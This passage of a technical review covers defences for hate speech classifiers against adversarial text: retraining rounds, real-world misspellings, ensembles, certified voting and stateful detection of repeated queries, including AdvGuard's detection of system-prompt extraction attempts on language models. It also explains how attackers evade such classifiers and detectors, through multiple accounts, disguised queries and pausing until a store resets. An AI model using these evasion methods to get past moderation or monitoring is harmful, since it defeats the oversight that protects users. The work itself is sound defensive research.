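After the third round, Dinan and colleagues showed crowdworkers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply. The share of messages that got past the model rose from 18.3% to 76.8%. Many of these replies were offensive only as an answer to the earlier messages. Giving a new model those messages as well as the reply raised its F1-score from 59.0 to 66.4. A platform that scores replies in isolation will therefore miss some abuse, however well it trains the classifier.

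The same thing happened with emoji. A model trained on all four rounds of DynaHate misclassified more than 60% of the first emoji texts. Training it on one round of about 2,000 emoji texts raised its F1-score on the emoji test from 0.49 to 0.77, and two more rounds brought no further improvement (0.76 after each). Its score on DynaHate's own tests fell only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.84.

So these rounds of retraining can quickly fix a weakness that the writers have found, but they give little protection against weaknesses the writers haven't found yet. None of the three studies tested its retrained models against an automatic attack such as TextFooler, so their results don't show whether the models would resist one.

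### Spellings from real posts

Developers can train classifiers on misspellings that users have already invented. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million English texts. Their program gives each word a code based on its sound, so "Smith" and "Smyth" get the same code. It treats two words as spellings of the same word if their codes match and they differ by only a letter or so.

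Automatic attacks produce rather different spellings from those people write. When the researchers generated misspellings of offensive words with TextBugger, only 7.1% of them appeared in 34 million comments on news sites. For DeepWordBug, the figure was 0.27%. A classifier trained on DeepWordBug's output therefore learns mostly from spellings that people don't use, although an attacker who runs DeepWordBug will use them.

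Le and colleagues trained BERT on altered spellings that people had written in a separate set of comments, then attacked it with spellings from their own collection. The attack success rate fell from 72% to 41% on toxic comments and from 82% to 30% on hateful tweets. Cleaning the text with a spelling corrector lowered both rates only to about 65%.

When the attack could also use TextBugger's misspellings, the defended model lost most of its protection. The attack succeeded on 72% of the toxic comments, compared with 82% for the undefended model. Against a model that read only the sound codes, the attack with real spellings succeeded on only 14% of toxic comments, but the combined attack succeeded on 86%.

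The researchers trained no second model on synthetic misspellings, so the experiments don't directly compare the two kinds of training data. The combined attack shows that real spellings alone aren't enough, and a developer would do better to include both kinds. Le and colleagues keep their full list private and consider access requests individually, while *CRYPTEXT* (2023) describes a later database and toolkit of human-written spellings. A platform can also collect spellings from its own posts, which lets it pick up new ones as its users invent them.

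### Language models as writers and checkers

Recent studies have tried using language models for parts of this work. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) found GPT-4o-mini's work comparable to that of human annotators on an earlier task, then had it rewrite hateful texts as harmless ones, producing more than 8,000 pairs. This is close to writing contrast texts, but the pairs were meant to train models that clean up hateful language. The rewrites may change more than the few words that a good contrast text changes.

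*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' labels with human labels for training classifiers, using 278,000 German TikTok comments. The classifiers trained on the models' labels did better, at about a tenth of the cost, but only when the models answered the same two questions as the human annotators. Only GPT-5.2 matched the human balance of false positives and false negatives, while the other variants flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition. Hakimi and colleagues still regard people as essential for evaluation. The TikTok comments were also ordinary, and texts that people write to fool a classifier are harder to label correctly.

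Shen and colleagues recommend continually updating classifiers with text from language models, partly because human annotation may not keep up. But none of this work shows that a language model can replace the people who attack the classifier. If the result with crowdworkers carries over, hateful examples from a language model would be weak training data unless the model was given the classifier's predictions and adjusted its examples in response.

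### Organising a round

Crowdworkers are easier to recruit as writers, but trained annotators can follow detailed guidelines and imitate real hate speech. Both need supervision. Some DynaHate annotators repeatedly entered the same sentence, changing only the group it mentioned, until Vidgen and colleagues banned the practice. Kirk and colleagues warn that writers can run out of ideas and start producing unrealistic texts. A small team also shares habits, so developers should set aside all the work of some writers for testing.

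A text can appear to fool the model because the writer gave it the wrong label. In DynaHate's first round, a second annotator checked every text, and experts reviewed 1,011 disputed ones and discarded 385. In round two, three to five people checked each original text that had fooled the model. Agreement among checkers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.82 in round two to 0.52 in round four as the writers moved towards subtler hate, so the later labels are less certain.

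**Pay and protection.** DynaHate and Hatemoji both paid annotators £16 an hour, almost 50% above the local living wage at the time of DynaHate. DynaHate also paid for training and meetings. If Hatemoji's ten annotators and one expert worked full time for the three weeks, their wages came to about £20,000, or between £3 and £4 per checked text. The work is unpleasant, and more than half of the DynaHate annotators had been targets of online abuse. The teams held daily meetings, and the Hatemoji team also provided briefings, regular check-ins and mental health support.

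When a classifier is retrained, new texts can easily have too little effect because old ones far outnumber them. Vidgen and colleagues had about 469,000 older texts, so they repeated the first round's texts 5 times in the training data and the second round's 100 times. They also kept texts from earlier rounds when they trained on later ones. A model trained only on round four scored 72 on the round-one test, compared with 92 for the model trained on everything up to round three.

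**Frequency.** The first round on emoji brought nearly all of the gain, so it makes sense to move on to a different kind of text after one or two rounds. A new round also makes sense when users find a new way past the classifier. After the last retraining, the writers should try to fool the classifier once more, only to measure the result.

### Ordinary posts

A classifier might improve on texts that people wrote to fool it without improving on the posts a platform receives. The main results from DynaHate and Hatemoji are little evidence of improvement on real posts, because they come entirely from texts written for the research. Just over half of DynaHate's texts are hateful, while most posts on a platform are harmless, so even a small rise in the false positive rate would affect many people.

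The best evidence comes from the Wikipedia comments, and it partly supports the objection. The F1-score on these comments fell from 83.3 to 78.0 after three rounds of attack. It was 82.1 after training on the same number of offensive messages that people wrote without trying to fool a model, so most of the loss seems to come from the adversarial texts. Those texts had no harmless counterparts, which may explain much of the loss.

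Models trained with harmless counterparts can still mistake neutral mentions of a minority for hate. Kirk and colleagues tested their models on such sentences, with no emoji. The models from the first two rounds of retraining got only 45% and 43% of them right, even though half of their new training texts were contrast texts.

Testing on an ordinary sample of posts can also hide the benefit of this training, because few of those posts were written to evade a classifier. Developers therefore need two tests. The first uses a random sample of current posts. In the second, people try to fool both the old and the retrained model, with thresholds set so that both models have the same false positive rate on the random sample.

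## Ensembles, random model choice and certified voting

Even after a classifier is retrained, an attacker needs to find only one gap in it. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one verdict, so an altered text has to fool enough of them to change it. This helps less when the models fail on the same texts.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose three classifiers each misjudge 30% of attacked texts and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, exactly two err on 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9% of the texts and all three err on 0.3³ = 2.7%, so the majority is wrong on 21.6%. With 25 such classifiers, it would be wrong on less than 2%. But if the classifiers all err on the same texts, the majority is wrong on 30%, however many there are.

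Real classifiers fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, they all succeed or fail together on a share c of the texts and err independently on the rest, which makes c the correlation between any two classifiers' errors. The majority of three is then wrong on a share

0.30c + 0.216(1 − c)

of the texts. With c = 0.5, that is 25.8%, so half the benefit has gone. Going from three classifiers to 25 lowers the error to about 16%, and no number of extra classifiers can bring it below 15%. Lowering c to 0.2 would bring the error of the same 25 classifiers down to about 7%. Developers therefore gain more from making the members different than from adding more of them.

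Voting can also increase errors. If an attack fools each of three classifiers on 70% of texts, independently, the majority vote is wrong on 78.4%. An ensemble needs classifiers that each withstand the attack more than half the time.

These figures assume one altered version of each text, while a real attacker tries many. Suppose each new wording has a 30% chance of fooling a single classifier and a 21.6% chance of fooling the majority. If the results for different wordings were independent, an attacker who tried ten would fool the single classifier at least once 97% of the time and the majority 91% of the time. Similar wordings tend to get similar scores, so both figures are too high for a real attack. Still, much of the advantage of voting against one altered version can disappear when the attacker tries many.

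An operator could instead flag a text whenever any of the three classifiers flags it, so an attacker would have to fool all three. This also produces more false positives. If each classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag about 14.3%.

### Why classifiers fail together

Attacks that transfer between classifiers are direct evidence that the classifiers share errors. In HateBench, 21% to 50% of the texts that fooled a surrogate also fooled its target. If the two had been members of one ensemble, a single search would have defeated both on those texts.

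Hate speech classifiers are likely to share weaknesses because developers train them on the same few public collections and start from the same few language models, and the resulting models rely on the same cues, such as slurs and group names. In HateBench, attacks transferred best when the surrogate and target shared a base model. Combining a character-based model with one that reads word pieces should make their errors on misspelled text less correlated, because a misspelling changes their inputs in different ways. It would probably help less against a paraphrase that removes every hateful word.

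In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) gave the classic warning about combining weak defences. They studied three combinations on image classifiers. Two had components that their designers had chosen to work well together, and the third joined three independent defences. An adaptive attacker could fool every component and every combination with only slight changes to the image.

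*ATHENA* (2020) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It trains each member on data altered by a different transformation, applies the same transformation to that member's new inputs, and lets the members vote. Its experiments suggest that two or three transformations are unlikely to work against every kind of attack, but that many diverse ones can complement each other. This fits the arithmetic above, since more diversity means a lower c. But members that complement each other against existing attacks may still fail together when an attacker searches for an input that fools the whole vote, as He and colleagues' combinations did.

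### A stack of 42 models

A stacked system trains another model to combine its members' outputs instead of counting their votes. Mosquera (2020), in *amsqr at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, built one with attackers in mind for a research competition on offensive tweets. He reasoned that developers choose from a small number of pretrained models, so an attacker who guesses the base model can prepare an attack against it. Mixing many models and training sets should make such an attack less effective.

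The first level has 42 models, and a set of decision trees combines their scores. Some models read the raw tweet and others a cleaned version. They were trained on about seven collections of comments, posts and film reviews. The models are less diverse than their number suggests, because 24 of the inputs to the trees are scores for six categories of toxicity from just two kinds of network, run with and without text cleaning, and another input is the number of question marks.

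On the 2020 test set, the stack had an F1-score of 0.9135, averaged over both classes, and its best member scored 0.9139. On the 2019 test set, the stack scored 0.826 and its best member 0.800. The best member was a different model each year, and the BERT model that led in 2020 scored only 0.763 on the 2019 tweets. Developers can't know in advance which model will work best on next year's posts, which is a good reason to combine several.

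Mosquera ran no attack against the system and left attack scenarios to future work, so its results don't show that it is robust. The false positives also show how a single mistake can affect a whole stack. In the tweets used to train the combining model, 79% of those containing words such as "sucks" or "disgusting" were labelled offensive, compared with 55% in the 2020 test set. The combining model learned this bias from its training labels, so the 42 first-level models couldn't correct it.

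### Rewriting a post and scoring every version

The most elaborate ensemble for harmful text is ARHOCD, which Chai and colleagues published in December 2025. It combines several versions of each post as well as several classifiers, and works in four steps.

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rewrites the post several times. The prompt warns that the text may contain misspellings, swapped synonyms or rephrasing, and asks for new versions with the same meaning.
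2. Five classifiers score the original and every rewrite. They are BERT and four related models: DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT.
3. A small neural network assigns a weight to each score in the resulting grid.
4. The system adds up the weighted scores and flags the post if the total exceeds the threshold.

Here is an invented grid with three classifiers and two rewrites.

| | Original post | Rewrite 1 | Rewrite 2 |
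|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Classifier B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Classifier C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The three scores for the original average 0.40, so at a threshold of 0.5 an ordinary ensemble would let the post through. All nine scores average 0.63, so the post is flagged. The attacker tuned the original wording to get a low score, and the rewrites lose much of that tuning.

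The starting weights are based on the assumption that disagreement means unreliability. A version gets less weight if the classifiers' scores for it vary widely, and a classifier gets less weight if its scores vary widely across versions. In the grid, the variance is 0.047 for the original and 0.007 for each rewrite, so the original gets less weight. The effect is limited because one version's starting weight can be at most e (about 2.7) times another's. The neural network then adjusts these weights using labelled examples.

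Chai and colleagues split the training data in two and alter texts in both halves with randomly chosen attacks. They train the classifiers on one half with the weights fixed, then the weighting network on the other half with the classifiers fixed, and repeat. If both were trained on the same texts, the network would learn to rely too heavily on the classifiers, because its training would include only their outputs on texts they had already learned. Ordinary adversarial training of an ensemble hardens only the member classifiers, while this method also trains the weighting network on altered texts.

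The rule about disagreement has a weakness that goes back to correlated errors. For any version of the post, the average squared error of the classifiers' scores is

variance of the scores + (average score − correct answer)².

Chai and colleagues assume that the second term is the same for every version because all the versions mean the same thing, so only the variance distinguishes them. But an attacker chooses a text because its average score is wrong. If all three classifiers gave the original a score of 0.1, its variance would be zero and the rule would give it the highest starting weight. The rule therefore helps the defender when an attack fools some of the classifiers, but hurts when the attack fools them all.

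### What the experiments measured

The hate speech experiments used ETHOS, a collection of 998 online comments, and four attacks that changed characters, words, sentences, or several of these at once. They tested a simpler version of the system that gives every score in the grid the same weight. Each figure below is the highest success rate among the four attacks.

| Defence | Worst attack success rate on ETHOS |
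|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 68.2% |
| BERT with rewriting | 34.1% |
| Five adversarially trained classifiers, majority vote, no rewriting | 33.2% |
| Five classifiers with rewriting | 26.2% |

Rewriting alone and the ensemble alone each roughly halved the success rate, and combining them lowered it by another seven or eight points. But the test set has only 100 comments, so each figure has a margin of error of about nine points. The success rate also averages two rates, one for hateful comments that the classifier passes and one for harmless comments that it flags, so the rate for evasion alone could be higher or lower.

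The main results for the full system with learned weights concern rumours, not hate speech. Chai and colleagues tested it on 6,425 tweets about news events, using an attack it hadn't trained on, and the attack succeeded 13.2% of the time. With the same rewriting but only one classifier, the attack succeeded 23% to 32% of the time, depending on the classifier. With five classifiers and fixed weights, it succeeded 14.8% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from using five classifiers, and the learned weights, the most complicated part of the design, lowered the rate by less than two percentage points. The attack succeeded 14.2% of the time against a competing method that asks a language model to repair the post and then uses the same five classifiers.

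The five classifiers err on 28.4% of texts on average. If each had that error rate and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong on about 14% of texts, which is very close to the observed rates. The comparison is rough because the system averages scores instead of counting votes, but it suggests that the classifiers' errors on these texts were nearly unrelated. This is desirable in an ensemble, but it is also expected if nobody had searched for texts that fool all five.

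Nobody seems to have attacked the whole system. Chai and colleagues rightly assume that the attacker knows the details of the detector. But their account of the experiments describes a replay test, in which they made one altered copy of the test set for each attack and scored every method on it. An attack on the whole system would have to send each candidate wording through the rewriting and all five classifiers, and keep the wordings whose rewrites also score low. The obvious wordings to try are those whose hateful meaning a language model preserves but a classifier misses, such as allusions.

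### What the lower bound assumes

Chai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance of a correct verdict. For N rewrites and M classifiers whose scores all have the same variance σ², it says that

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1) · M · δ²),

where δ is the distance between the average expected score and the threshold. If σ and δ are equal, one classifier with no rewrites gets a useless bound of zero. Five classifiers with five rewrites, which makes 30 scores, get 1 − 1/30, or 96.7%.

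The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average is far from its expected value. The proof treats the 30 scores as independent, but they come from related classifiers scoring versions of the same post. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average would be 0.52σ² instead of 0.033σ², and the bound would drop from 96.7% to 48%.

The proof also assumes that the original post has the same expected score as its rewrites, as if it were chosen at random from texts with that meaning, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. It further assumes that every classifier does better than guessing on the post's meaning. If all five misclassify a kind of hate, the average score lies on the wrong side of the threshold, and more rewrites make the wrong verdict more certain. The bound explains why averaging helps with ordinary variation in wording, but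 it doesn't limit what a deliberate attack can achieve.

### The cost per post

A system with M classifiers and N rewrites needs M(N + 1) classifier calls for each post, plus the rewriting. With five of each, that is 30 calls and one request to a language model about 70 times the size of BERT. Chai and colleagues consider the system practical to run, but a platform that now makes one call per post, with a million posts a day, would go from one million classifier calls a day to 30 million. It would also have to generate five million rewrites.

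An operator could save money by sending only borderline posts to the full system. This would catch many current attacks, which stop as soon as a text scores below the threshold. An attacker who knew about this rule could keep going until the score was too low to count as borderline. Checking a random sample of low-scoring posts would at least show how often that happens.

### Choosing among expert heads at random

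*SHIELD* (2020) turns a single model into an ensemble with little overhead. It replaces only the last layer of a trained classifier with several small networks, called expert heads. For each input, the system combines the heads using partly random weights. This patch needs no additional training data.

Making the score vary partly at random is meant to disrupt the attacker's search, because the attacker can't easily tell which changes to the text lowered the score. In tests on three text datasets, with 14 black-box attacks and four kinds of classifier, *SHIELD* reports robustness gains of 15% to 70% and better results than six other defences.

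All the heads read the same internal representation of the text, so an alteration that distorts this representation affects all of them, and c is probably high. Much of the protection then has to come from the randomness, which an attacker can average out. Suppose that removing a certain word lowers the score by 0.05 on average, while the random weights move each score by about 0.10. An attacker who compares one score from before the removal with one from after sees a drop about 64% of the time. Averaging 16 queries for each version raises this to 92%. The attack then needs 16 times as many queries, which would mean more than 5,000 per text for the average TextFooler attack on Perspective.

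That would be a real obstacle on a platform that counts queries, but only a minor one if the attacker has a surrogate. A copy trained on the classifier's random answers learns roughly their average, which gives the attacker a steady score to search against. Some developers instead build ensembles to make copying itself harder. Carlini and colleagues recommend holding the randomness fixed before testing, which would show how much of the 15% to 70% remains once the search works normally.

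Random verdicts also let attackers succeed by resubmitting the same post. If a hateful post has a 20% chance of passing each time, someone who submits it five times has a 67% chance of getting it through. The operator can prevent this by deriving the random weights from the text and a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same verdict. But an attacker can still get another chance by making a trivial edit, unless the system removes such edits first.

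### Certified voting

All the results so far depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Certified voting can prove that no change within a precisely defined set will alter the classifier's verdict. It adapts randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly disturbed copies of an input and takes the majority verdict. For text, the disturbance can be masking, which replaces most of the words in each copy with blanks. Developers train the classifier on masked texts so that it can classify these copies.

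Take a post of 20 words and keep two of them in each copy. There are C(20,2) = 190 ways to choose two words from 20, so there are 190 possible copies. Now an attacker alters two words. Any copy that shows neither of them is identical before and after the attack, so the classifier gives it the same verdict. Such a copy takes both its words from the other 18, and there are C(18,2) = 153 of these. The share of copies that contain at least one altered word is therefore

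1 − C(18,2)/C(20,2) = 1 − 153/190 = 0.195.

At worst, the attack changes all of those copies from hateful to harmless. If a share p of the copies was classified as hateful before the attack, at least p − 0.195 still is afterwards. The verdict therefore can't change if p − 0.195 is more than 0.5, so p must exceed 69.5%. This holds whichever two words the attacker picks and whatever replaces them, even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

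The same calculation for other numbers of altered words shows how quickly the requirement rises.

| Words altered, out of 20 | Copies containing an altered word | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | over 60.0% |
| 2 | 19.5% | over 69.5% |
| 3 | 28.4% | over 78.4% |
| 4 | 36.8% | over 86.8% |
| 5 | 44.7% | over 94.7% |
| 6 | 52.1% | no share is enough |

Keeping more words makes each copy easier to classify but exposes it to more alterations. When each copy keeps five words, the guarantee can cover at most two altered words.

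Longer posts have too many copies to run them all. Choosing five words from 50, for example, gives more than two million. The operator instead draws a random sample of copies and calculates a lower confidence limit for p. If the classifier labels 760 of 1,000 copies hateful, p is almost certainly above 71%, so a post that needs 69.5% is certified. With 76 of 100, the limit is only about 63%, which is too low to certify the same post. A certificate can therefore take around a thousand classifier calls per post, far more than ARHOCD's 30.

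Zeng, Zheng and colleagues proposed this kind of masking in 2021 and called it RanMASK. They certified more than half of the items in a collection of short news texts against any change to five words, and more than half of the sentences in a collection from film reviews against any change to two.

Chai and colleagues object that such methods treat all words alike, while attackers target the most influential ones. This doesn't affect masking's guarantee, which holds whichever words the attacker chooses. But the objection does apply to accuracy, because masking hides important words as often as unimportant ones.

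Nearly any two words of a sports report suggest sport, which probably helps explain the good result on news, but a single slur may be the only sign that a post is hateful. If each copy keeps two of a post's 20 words, only 10% of copies contain the slur, so the hateful label is unlikely to get 69.5% of the vote. Lowering the required share doesn't help, because an attacker who alters the slur affects exactly the 10% of copies that contained it. If the hate lies in the combination of an insult and a group's name, only one copy in 190 contains both. A classifier could reach high vote shares by calling almost any copy with a group's name hateful, but it would then flag many harmless posts about that group.

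### Where the guarantee stops

The certificate covers replacing up to a fixed number of words without moving any of them. A misspelling counts as one replaced word, so character-level attacks are covered in the same way as synonyms. In HateBench, TextFooler changed about one word in nine, or roughly two in a post of 20, which is few enough for the certificate to cover. But after adversarial training, the attack on the tweet classifier in the study by Bespalov and colleagues had to change a third of the words, which exceeds the limit in the table. A paraphrase may change nearly all of them. Splitting, joining, adding or deleting words changes the length of the text, so the comparison between copies no longer works. Text-CRS, a later method, extends certification to inserted, deleted and reordered words, again only up to a stated amount.

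SAFER, another certified method, replaces words with random synonyms instead of masking them. Its guarantee covers only replacements from a fixed list of synonyms, and attackers can use words outside that list. Chai and colleagues tested SAFER on ETHOS without calculating certificates. The character-level attack succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for plain BERT. An attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded more often against SAFER than against plain BERT, at 61.0% compared with 53.6%.

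A certificate also guarantees only that the verdict stays the same, even if it is wrong. If the classifier misses a hateful post, it may be certified to miss altered versions of it too. Changing two words can also make a hateful sentence harmless, as in DynaHate's contrast texts. A classifier certified against any change to two words has to give both sentences the same verdict, so it must be wrong about one of them. SAFER avoids most of this conflict by covering only synonym substitutions, but an attacker can easily make changes that its guarantee doesn't cover.

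## Detecting repeated attempts to find a wording that passes

With cleaning, retraining and voting, the classifier still judges each post on its own. An operator can also look at the sequence of posts, because someone searching for a wording that passes usually submits many versions of the same text. Researchers call this stateful detection because the system keeps a record, or state, of earlier queries. In HateBench, the attacks that change characters or words averaged 82 to 504 queries per text. HateBench recommends watching for such bursts of similar queries but doesn't test a detector.

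### From similar posts to an alarm

A stateful detector runs alongside the classifier and goes through the same steps for every post.

1. It turns the post into an embedding or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a set of hashes, which are short codes computed from pieces of the text and hard to turn back into it.
2. It looks for the most similar entries in its store of recent posts. These are the post's nearest neighbours.
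3. It raises an alarm if too many neighbours lie within a set distance.
4. It adds the new entry to the store and deletes entries older than, say, a day.

After an alarm, the operator can slow the account down, block the post or send it to a reviewer.

For example, a 20-word post contains 18 runs of three consecutive words, and the detector stores a hash of each run. Two posts count as neighbours if they share at least 60% of their runs, and a post with ten neighbours triggers the alarm.

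Word-level attacks like TextFooler first test the words one at a time. Each word belongs to at most three runs, so two versions that each change a different word still share at least 12 of their 18 runs, or 67%. All these versions are neighbours, and the 11th query triggers the alarm. An average TextFooler attack on Perspective took 329 queries, so the alarm would come about 3% of the way through. The version that finally passes would probably be a neighbour too, because TextFooler would change about two words in a post of this length, which again leaves at least 12 runs intact. A reviewer could therefore catch the final text even if the alarm didn't stop the search.

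If the operator required an overlap of 80%, most of the early versions would no longer count as neighbours. The alarm would come later, when the attacker tried several replacements for the same word, but a stricter rule produces fewer false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off between detection and false positives.

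### Two detectors built for images

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that keeps a separate history for each account. A neural network E turns every image into 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar numbers to an image and to rotated, shifted or brightened copies of it. A new image x triggers an alarm when its average distance from its k nearest neighbours x₁, …, xₖ is below a threshold ρ:

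(1/k) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖ < ρ.

They chose k = 50 and set ρ so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger an alarm. After an alarm, the system clears the account's history and the operator closes the account.

One standard attack took 325,200 queries per image on average and triggered 6,377 alarms. Another took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. As *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out, this detector can raise at most one alarm for every k + 1 queries, here 51, so it raised nearly every alarm it could.

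Both attacks still succeeded every time, because the test assumed that the attacker would open a new account after each alarm. The protection therefore depends on how hard or expensive it is to get new accounts. The same design would protect a hate speech classifier less, because text attacks use far fewer queries. An attack of 329 queries can trigger at most six alarms, so the attacker would lose at most six accounts instead of hundreds.

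The number of alarms also depended on how the detector represented each query. Chen and colleagues tested attackers who disguised each query to look unlike the others. The most effective disguise reduced the average to 97 alarms per successful attack. When the detector compared raw pixels instead of the network's 256 numbers, the same attack triggered only 12. For text, a detector that simply counts shared words might be similarly easy to evade.

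*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the separate histories with one store for all accounts. Its detector rounds an image's pixel values, slides a short window along them and hashes the contents at each position together with a secret value. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. If a new image shares more than 25 hashes with any earlier one, the system does not classify it. The account stays open, so an honest user loses only one answer to a false alarm.

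Li and colleagues compared the two detectors on the same set of small images, using five attacks. In the last two rows below, the attacker continues after every alarm.

| | Chen and colleagues | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| History | one per account | shared by all accounts |
| Alarm rule | small average distance from 50 neighbours | over 25 of 50 hashes shared with one earlier query |
| False positive rate | 0.1%, by choice of threshold | under 0.1% |
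| Attack queries flagged | 1.0–1.8% | 68.8–99.6% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 78–100% | 0% |

The older detector flagged a low share of queries mostly because it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. Blacklight has no such limit. It detected every attack across four image collections, usually within two to seven queries, although one slow-moving attack took 19 to 48.

Li and colleagues also tried several countermeasures they devised against Blacklight and still detected every successful attack at its normal distortion limit. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues later found, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), that adaptive attackers could succeed almost every time against detectors of this kind, including these two. The 0% in the table therefore applies only to less capable attackers.

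### Tests on text

Few published tests of stateful detection use text. Li and colleagues left language to future work, although they took the idea of fingerprints from programs that look for plagiarism and spam in text. *MalProtect* (2023) applies stateful detection to malware, so the method isn't limited to images.

The test closest to moderation appears to be that of AdvGuard, a defense for system prompts described in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026). System prompts are hidden instructions that a developer gives a language model, and attackers try to extract them by asking in many different ways. AdvGuard first scores each query alone. It then compares the query's embedding with those of earlier queries from the same session and links the query to the most similar one if the two are close enough. When a group of linked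 queries has an unusually high total similarity, a small neural network classifies the pattern of links as an attack or not.

Nayan and colleagues added the neural network because similarity alone flags too many honest users who rewrite something or ask follow-up questions. On a mixture of attacks and ordinary queries, AdvGuard had a true positive rate of 91% to 100% and a false positive rate of at most 3.4%. On ordinary multi-turn conversations, the false positive rate was between 1.3% and 3.4%. Checking a query took 33 milliseconds on average.

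They also tested AdvGuard against two existing attacks that choose each query based on the last answer. At most 1% of these attempts recovered the exact prompt. This is a harder test than a replay test, but an attack can react to refusals without being designed to beat the detector.

The results are weak evidence of how well a moderation service could detect repeated attempts to find a wording that passes. A request for a system prompt is often recognizable on its own, so AdvGuard's first step can block many attacks without any history of earlier requests. But someone looking for a wording that passes is trying to defeat that kind of check. Nayan and colleagues also exclude attackers who use several accounts. Their false positive rate is still informative because it comes from text that people might plausibly send, and it is more than 30 times the rate Li and colleagues measured on images.

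### Slogans, memes and edited posts

The false positive rates for the image detectors come from collections of mostly unrelated pictures. On a social network, harmless near-copies are common because people quote each other, repeat slogans and song lyrics, and fill in the same meme with different words. Under the rule in the example, the 11th person to post a slogan would trigger the alarm. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies this as a general weakness of detectors that compare queries one by one.

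Counting identical posts only once would remove many of these false alarms, because people often copy a slogan word for word, while someone searching for a version that passes must keep changing the text. The operator could also count only neighbours that the classifier flagged, since a search starts from a flagged text and ends when a version passes. Most memes and lyrics would then never trigger an alarm. The remaining false alarms would fall mainly on people whose posts the classifier already flags wrongly, such as those who reclaim a slur or quote hate speech to condemn it.

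Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use the classifier's scores to distinguish an attacker's search from harmless near-copies. In their example, a surveillance camera produces many nearly identical frames, but the score of one frame doesn't affect the next, whereas an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. Their detector groups similar images and then checks whether the scores within a group depend on one another over time. It reached a true positive rate of 1.00 with a false positive rate of at most 0.06, compared with 0.97 and 0.42 for another leading detector. They also report that it withstood an attack designed to evade stateful detectors.

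This method could help with slogans, because strangers who repeat a slogan don't adjust their wording to each other's scores. It would help less with a user who edits a blocked post. An honest user might remove an insult before trying again, while someone evading the classifier might disguise it. Both are reacting to the verdict, and both edits will probably lower the score. The number of attempts is a better guide, since few honest users will edit a post ten times. After many attempts, a person has to read the latest version and decide whether it is still hateful.

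When few people are searching for a wording that passes, even a low false positive rate makes most alarms false. Suppose a platform receives a million harmless posts a day and 20 people are searching. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise 1,000 false alarms, so even if it caught all 20 people, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. At AdvGuard's rate of 3.4%, it would raise 34,000 false alarms. An automatic ban would punish mostly innocent people, so a short delay or a human review is a better response.

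A platform can estimate its own false alarm rate by running the detector for a few weeks without acting on the alarms and having people review a sample of them.

### Many accounts and one store

If the system keeps a separate history for each account, an attacker can avoid alarms by spreading queries over several accounts. A shared store prevents this, but it also compares posts from unrelated people. One person's search for a wording that passes could lead the system to hold back another person's similar but harmless post. Someone could even cause this deliberately by flooding the store with versions of an opponent's slogan.

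Detection is also harder for public moderation services because a website may send all its users' posts through a single developer account. A popular meme on that site then looks to the service like one customer sending hundreds of near-copies, while an attacker on the site is hidden among its other users. The website can tell its users apart, so it is better placed to run the detector. But it can't see the testing if an attacker tries wordings through a separate developer account and posts only the version that passes.

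Storing past queries takes little space. Li and colleagues estimate about 2 GB for the fingerprints of a million images, and Chen and colleagues estimate 5.5 GB for the embeddings of 10.8 million. At those rates, a platform with 100 million posts a day would need about 200 GB for a day's fingerprints or 51 GB for a day's embeddings. Searching the stored queries is harder. The detector by Chen and colleagues takes time per query in proportion to the number of stored queries, while Blacklight's time per query stays nearly constant because it looks up matching hashes directly.

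It is harder to decide how long to keep the entries, because an attacker can pause after an alarm and resume when the store is empty again. Li and colleagues tested this against Blacklight with a daily reset, and the fastest attack would have taken 1,092 days at about one query a day. At that pace, a text attack of 329 queries would take about eleven months. If the detector tolerated ten similar queries a day, as in the example, the attack would take 33 days. Keeping entries for a week instead of a day would make the attack take about seven times as long.

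Longer storage also increases the privacy risk, which Chen and colleagues mention as a reason to avoid storing complete queries. The store would include posts that users deleted or that never appeared, many of them about religion, sexuality or ethnicity. Embeddings don't make this information anonymous, because anyone who has the store and the embedding program can check whether a particular sentence is in it. Hashes made with a secret value prevent this as long as the secret is safe, and Blacklight replaces the secret at each reset. An operator can reduce the risk further by storing only flagged posts, which are also the most useful for detecting a search, and by deleting the link to the account when the entry expires.

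### Paraphrases and copied classifiers

Paraphrasing attacks in HateBench averaged 11 to 19 queries per text. The detector by Chen and colleagues needs 51 queries before it can raise an alarm, so it would not detect them. Blacklight can flag the second query if it is similar enough to the first. To imitate a more efficient attacker, Li and colleagues kept only ten evenly spaced queries from each attack. Blacklight still detected 91% to 100% of attempts for three attack methods, but only 48% and 31% for the other two.

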